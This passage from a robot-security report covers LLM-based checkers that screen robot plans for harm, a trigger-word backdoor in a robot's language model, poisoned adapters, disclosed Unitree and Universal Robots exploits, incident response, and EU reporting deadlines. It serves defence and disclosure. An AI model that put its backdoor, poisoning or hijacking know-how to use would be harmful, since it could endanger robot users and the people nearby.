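For these models, checking step by step caught no more attacks and raised more false alarms. They flagged walking towards a bin, or throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but harmless. Three other models did better with the more elaborate method. When they read the whole plan at once, Llama 3.3 70B caught 78.7% of harmful plans, Mixtral 8x22B caught 53.2% and Phi-4 caught 50.7%. Removing irrelevant objects improved their recall by up to about 30% on the harder plans, and judging each step improved it further. Every method did worst on plans that threw away something important, such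 as keys or a phone. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Precision in a test is a poor guide to precision in a warehouse, where harmful plans are probably much rarer. Most drift alarms are false for the same reason, since real drift is rare. If half the test plans had been harmful, GPT-4o-mini's precision of 90.2% would mean that it flagged about 10% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a robot that makes 1,000 harmless plans a day would stop unnecessarily about 100 times a day.

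PROTEA comes from the Binghamton University team that built the trigger-word backdoor in a robot's language model. *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) quotes one of them, Shiqi Zhang, warning that "you can't just blindly trust LLMs with robots." PROTEA assumes a trusted language model and an accurate description of the room. If the maker built the planner and the checker from the same public model, one backdoor might affect both, so the checker should come from a different source. The team used a real arm only to show that it could carry out a harmful plan, which ended with medicine in a bin, and reported no detection rates for physical robots. PROTEA would suit a robot with a separate planner, but the picking robot's grasping policy goes straight from images to movements, with no written plan to check.

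### Responding to a disclosed fault

Suppose a researcher tells the maker about a flaw in the software that loads adapters. A specially made adapter file could let an attacker run commands on the robot. The maker could respond in seven steps:

1. Find the affected robots. The component list shows which releases contain the faulty software, and the field records show which robots run them. Say this gives 3,200 robots, plus 60 that have not reported for a week. The maker should treat those 60 as affected.
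2. Isolate them. The maker blocks whatever the attacker needs, in this case any adapter that comes from another machine. The robots can keep picking with the adapters they have, unless there are signs that someone has already used the flaw.
3. Keep evidence. Before anyone restarts or resets a suspect robot, a technician copies its logs, adapter, stored memory and the contents of its working memory, computes a hash of each copy and notes who made it. A restart erases the security chip's record of what the robot loaded, and a reset may delete the only sample of a malicious adapter.
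4. Revert or reset. If an update introduced the fault, the robots return to the version before it. If someone has corrupted what a robot learned, it loads a snapshot from before the attack, or no adapter at all.
5. Patch. The maker tests the corrected software and sends it out in stages, as with any update.
6. Notify customers, and the authorities where the law requires it. Customers need to know which robots have the flaw, what to switch off and when the patch will arrive.
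7. Confirm. The maker uses attestation to count the robots that run the patch, and keeps the case open until it has accounted for all 3,260.

Reverting to an earlier version can bring back an old vulnerability. Suppose the maker patched the robot's wireless software in October and released policy 4.3 in November. Version 4.3 is faulty, and the spare storage area holds a complete copy of the system from September. Restoring that copy brings back both policy 4.2 and the unpatched wireless software. Neither signature checks nor protection against replayed old versions will prevent this, because the maker signed the September copy and authorises its return.

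The maker can avoid this by reverting only the policy. It then has to test the old policy with the new software, because nobody has run that combination before. Whichever version it chooses, it should check every component against currently known vulnerabilities, since the list from September predates the October patch. It should also recheck learned states, because an adapter from June may have been trained on poisoned examples that the maker discovered in August.

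Updates can also restore weaknesses. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that Yarbo owners could change the shared administrator password, but every update restored it. A maker should therefore compare a robot's settings, as well as its files, before and after each update.

### Unitree's Bluetooth flaws

Two disclosures, a year apart, concerned the Bluetooth connection that owners of Unitree robots use to set up Wi-Fi. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes the first, UniPwn, which Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre made public on 20 September 2025. The exploit gave an attacker in Bluetooth range full control of the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The researchers said an infected robot could find and infect others nearby. According to PC Gamer, they complained that Unitree had shown no meaningful interest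 and given no date for a fix.

INCIBE's public record, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), lists firmware up to version 1.4.4 on the two humanoids and up to 1.1.8 on the others. CVE numbers are public identifiers for specific vulnerabilities.

On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, an attack on the G1 EDU, a separate model in the G1 line. It involves two flaws:

- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) covers the Bluetooth attack, for which the attacker had to be near the robot but needed no password or pairing.
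- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) covers an attack from a network the robot is on, through the feature that adds documents to its chatbot's knowledge.

Both records cover firmware versions up to 1.5.2. In the second attack, the upload feature let an unauthenticated user write files where they did not belong, so the attacker did not have to fool the chatbot.

The robot in the Bluetooth attack protected its setup with a secret key, but Unitree's cloud service would give that key to anyone with a free account, without checking whether they owned the robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that full access would let an attacker replace the robot's on-board AI models and disable its collision detection.

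| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Laflamme finds the cloud flaw |
| July 2026 | Unitree adds an ownership check to its cloud service |
| 6 August | Unitree pays him $5,000 for the two attacks |
| 27 August | He publishes the research |
| 28 August | The press can find no confirmed fixed firmware |
| 1 September | Unitree releases firmware 1.5.5.0 |

The change to the cloud service protected every robot at once, and owners did not have to install anything. SharkNinja repaired its vacuum flaw in the same way on 20 July, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. But The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the Bluetooth attack remained possible for someone whose account was linked to the robot or who already had its key. An attacker who collected keys before July could therefore still use them, and only new firmware could protect those robots.

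The evidence for the firmware fix is weaker. Modern Robotics & A.I., citing Laflamme, reports that version 1.5.5.0 is said to block the attack, but he has not checked this himself. He tested robot-to-robot spread with only two G1s in one room, so it is unknown how fast the attack would spread in a building full of robots.

Returning to older firmware can reopen repaired flaws. A G1 EDU rolled back from version 1.5.5.0 to 1.5.2 would again be open to UniBLEed, apart from the part that the cloud change blocks. One rolled back to 1.4.4 would probably regain the 2025 flaw as well. The recurrence suggests that a maker should review all of the surrounding code when it repairs a flaw. Unitree's response improved, since Laflamme praised how quickly the company worked with him, whereas the 2025 researchers had complained of silence.

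### A patch that customers must install

In May 2026, Universal Robots, a Danish company that makes robot arms that work beside people, disclosed a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software on its controllers. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) says that an attacker who could reach a network service called the Dashboard Server could run commands on the controller without logging in. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found it, and version 5.25.1 fixes it.

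A robot is exposed only if the Dashboard Server is on and the attacker can reach it, so two robots with identical software may differ in risk. If the maker of the picking robots used these arms, it would need the settings records as well as a list of software versions to decide which warehouses to call first.

The version number in an advisory also needs checking. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2026-8153 Detail*, at one point gave 5.21.1 as the first safe version. Universal Robots and the record that GCVE (2026) shows as updated on 11 May both give 5.25.1. A maker that searched its records using the wrong number would have wrongly treated robots running versions between the two as safe. Makers should search again whenever an advisory changes.

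Unlike Unitree's cloud change, this repair takes effect only when a customer downloads and installs the software (TechRadar, *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'*). Customers may have to wait for a gap in production, and a maker that has built a product around the arm must first test its grasping policy with the new controller software. For those who cannot update at once, Universal Robots advises putting the robot behind a firewall, switching off the Dashboard Server if nothing uses it, and allowing connections only from trusted machines. CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) gives similar advice on isolation. CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw when it published the notice on 14 May.

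### Reporting deadlines and a public database

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using. This duty began 15 months before most of the Act's other duties, and it also covers products sold before December 2027. Makers report through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

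| Report | Vulnerability that attackers are using | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning about it | Within 24 hours of learning about it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning about it | Within 72 hours of learning about it |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

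If the picking-robot maker learned at 9 a.m. on Monday 2 November that someone was exploiting the adapter flaw, it would have to send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If a patch was ready on 9 November, the final report would be due by 23 November. The maker must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about it.

A flaw that a researcher reports privately does not start the reporting deadline unless there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. The Universal Robots flaw would not have required a report in May, even if the duty had already applied. A single drift alarm should not start the deadline either, since fewer than 2% of alarms are real in the earlier example, but the maker still has to investigate alarms promptly. The rules apply less clearly to a poisoned adapter, because the attacker may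 have used only misleading boxes. Severe incidents include those that harm a product's ability to protect the integrity of important functions, so a maker that confirms deliberate poisoning should probably report it.

Public databases help makers find flaws in parts they did not build. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the Robotic Hacking Community launched a database of weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software on 2 December 2026. According to the group's profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, its robot-hacking event comes from researchers at VicOne, a security company that stands to gain from demand for robot security. Of the 255 robot-specific entries, 167 (65.5%) described flaws that an attacker could use over a network without a login or any action by the user. A fix was confirmed for 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% of the entries for AI software.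 Some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the true share for robots could be higher.
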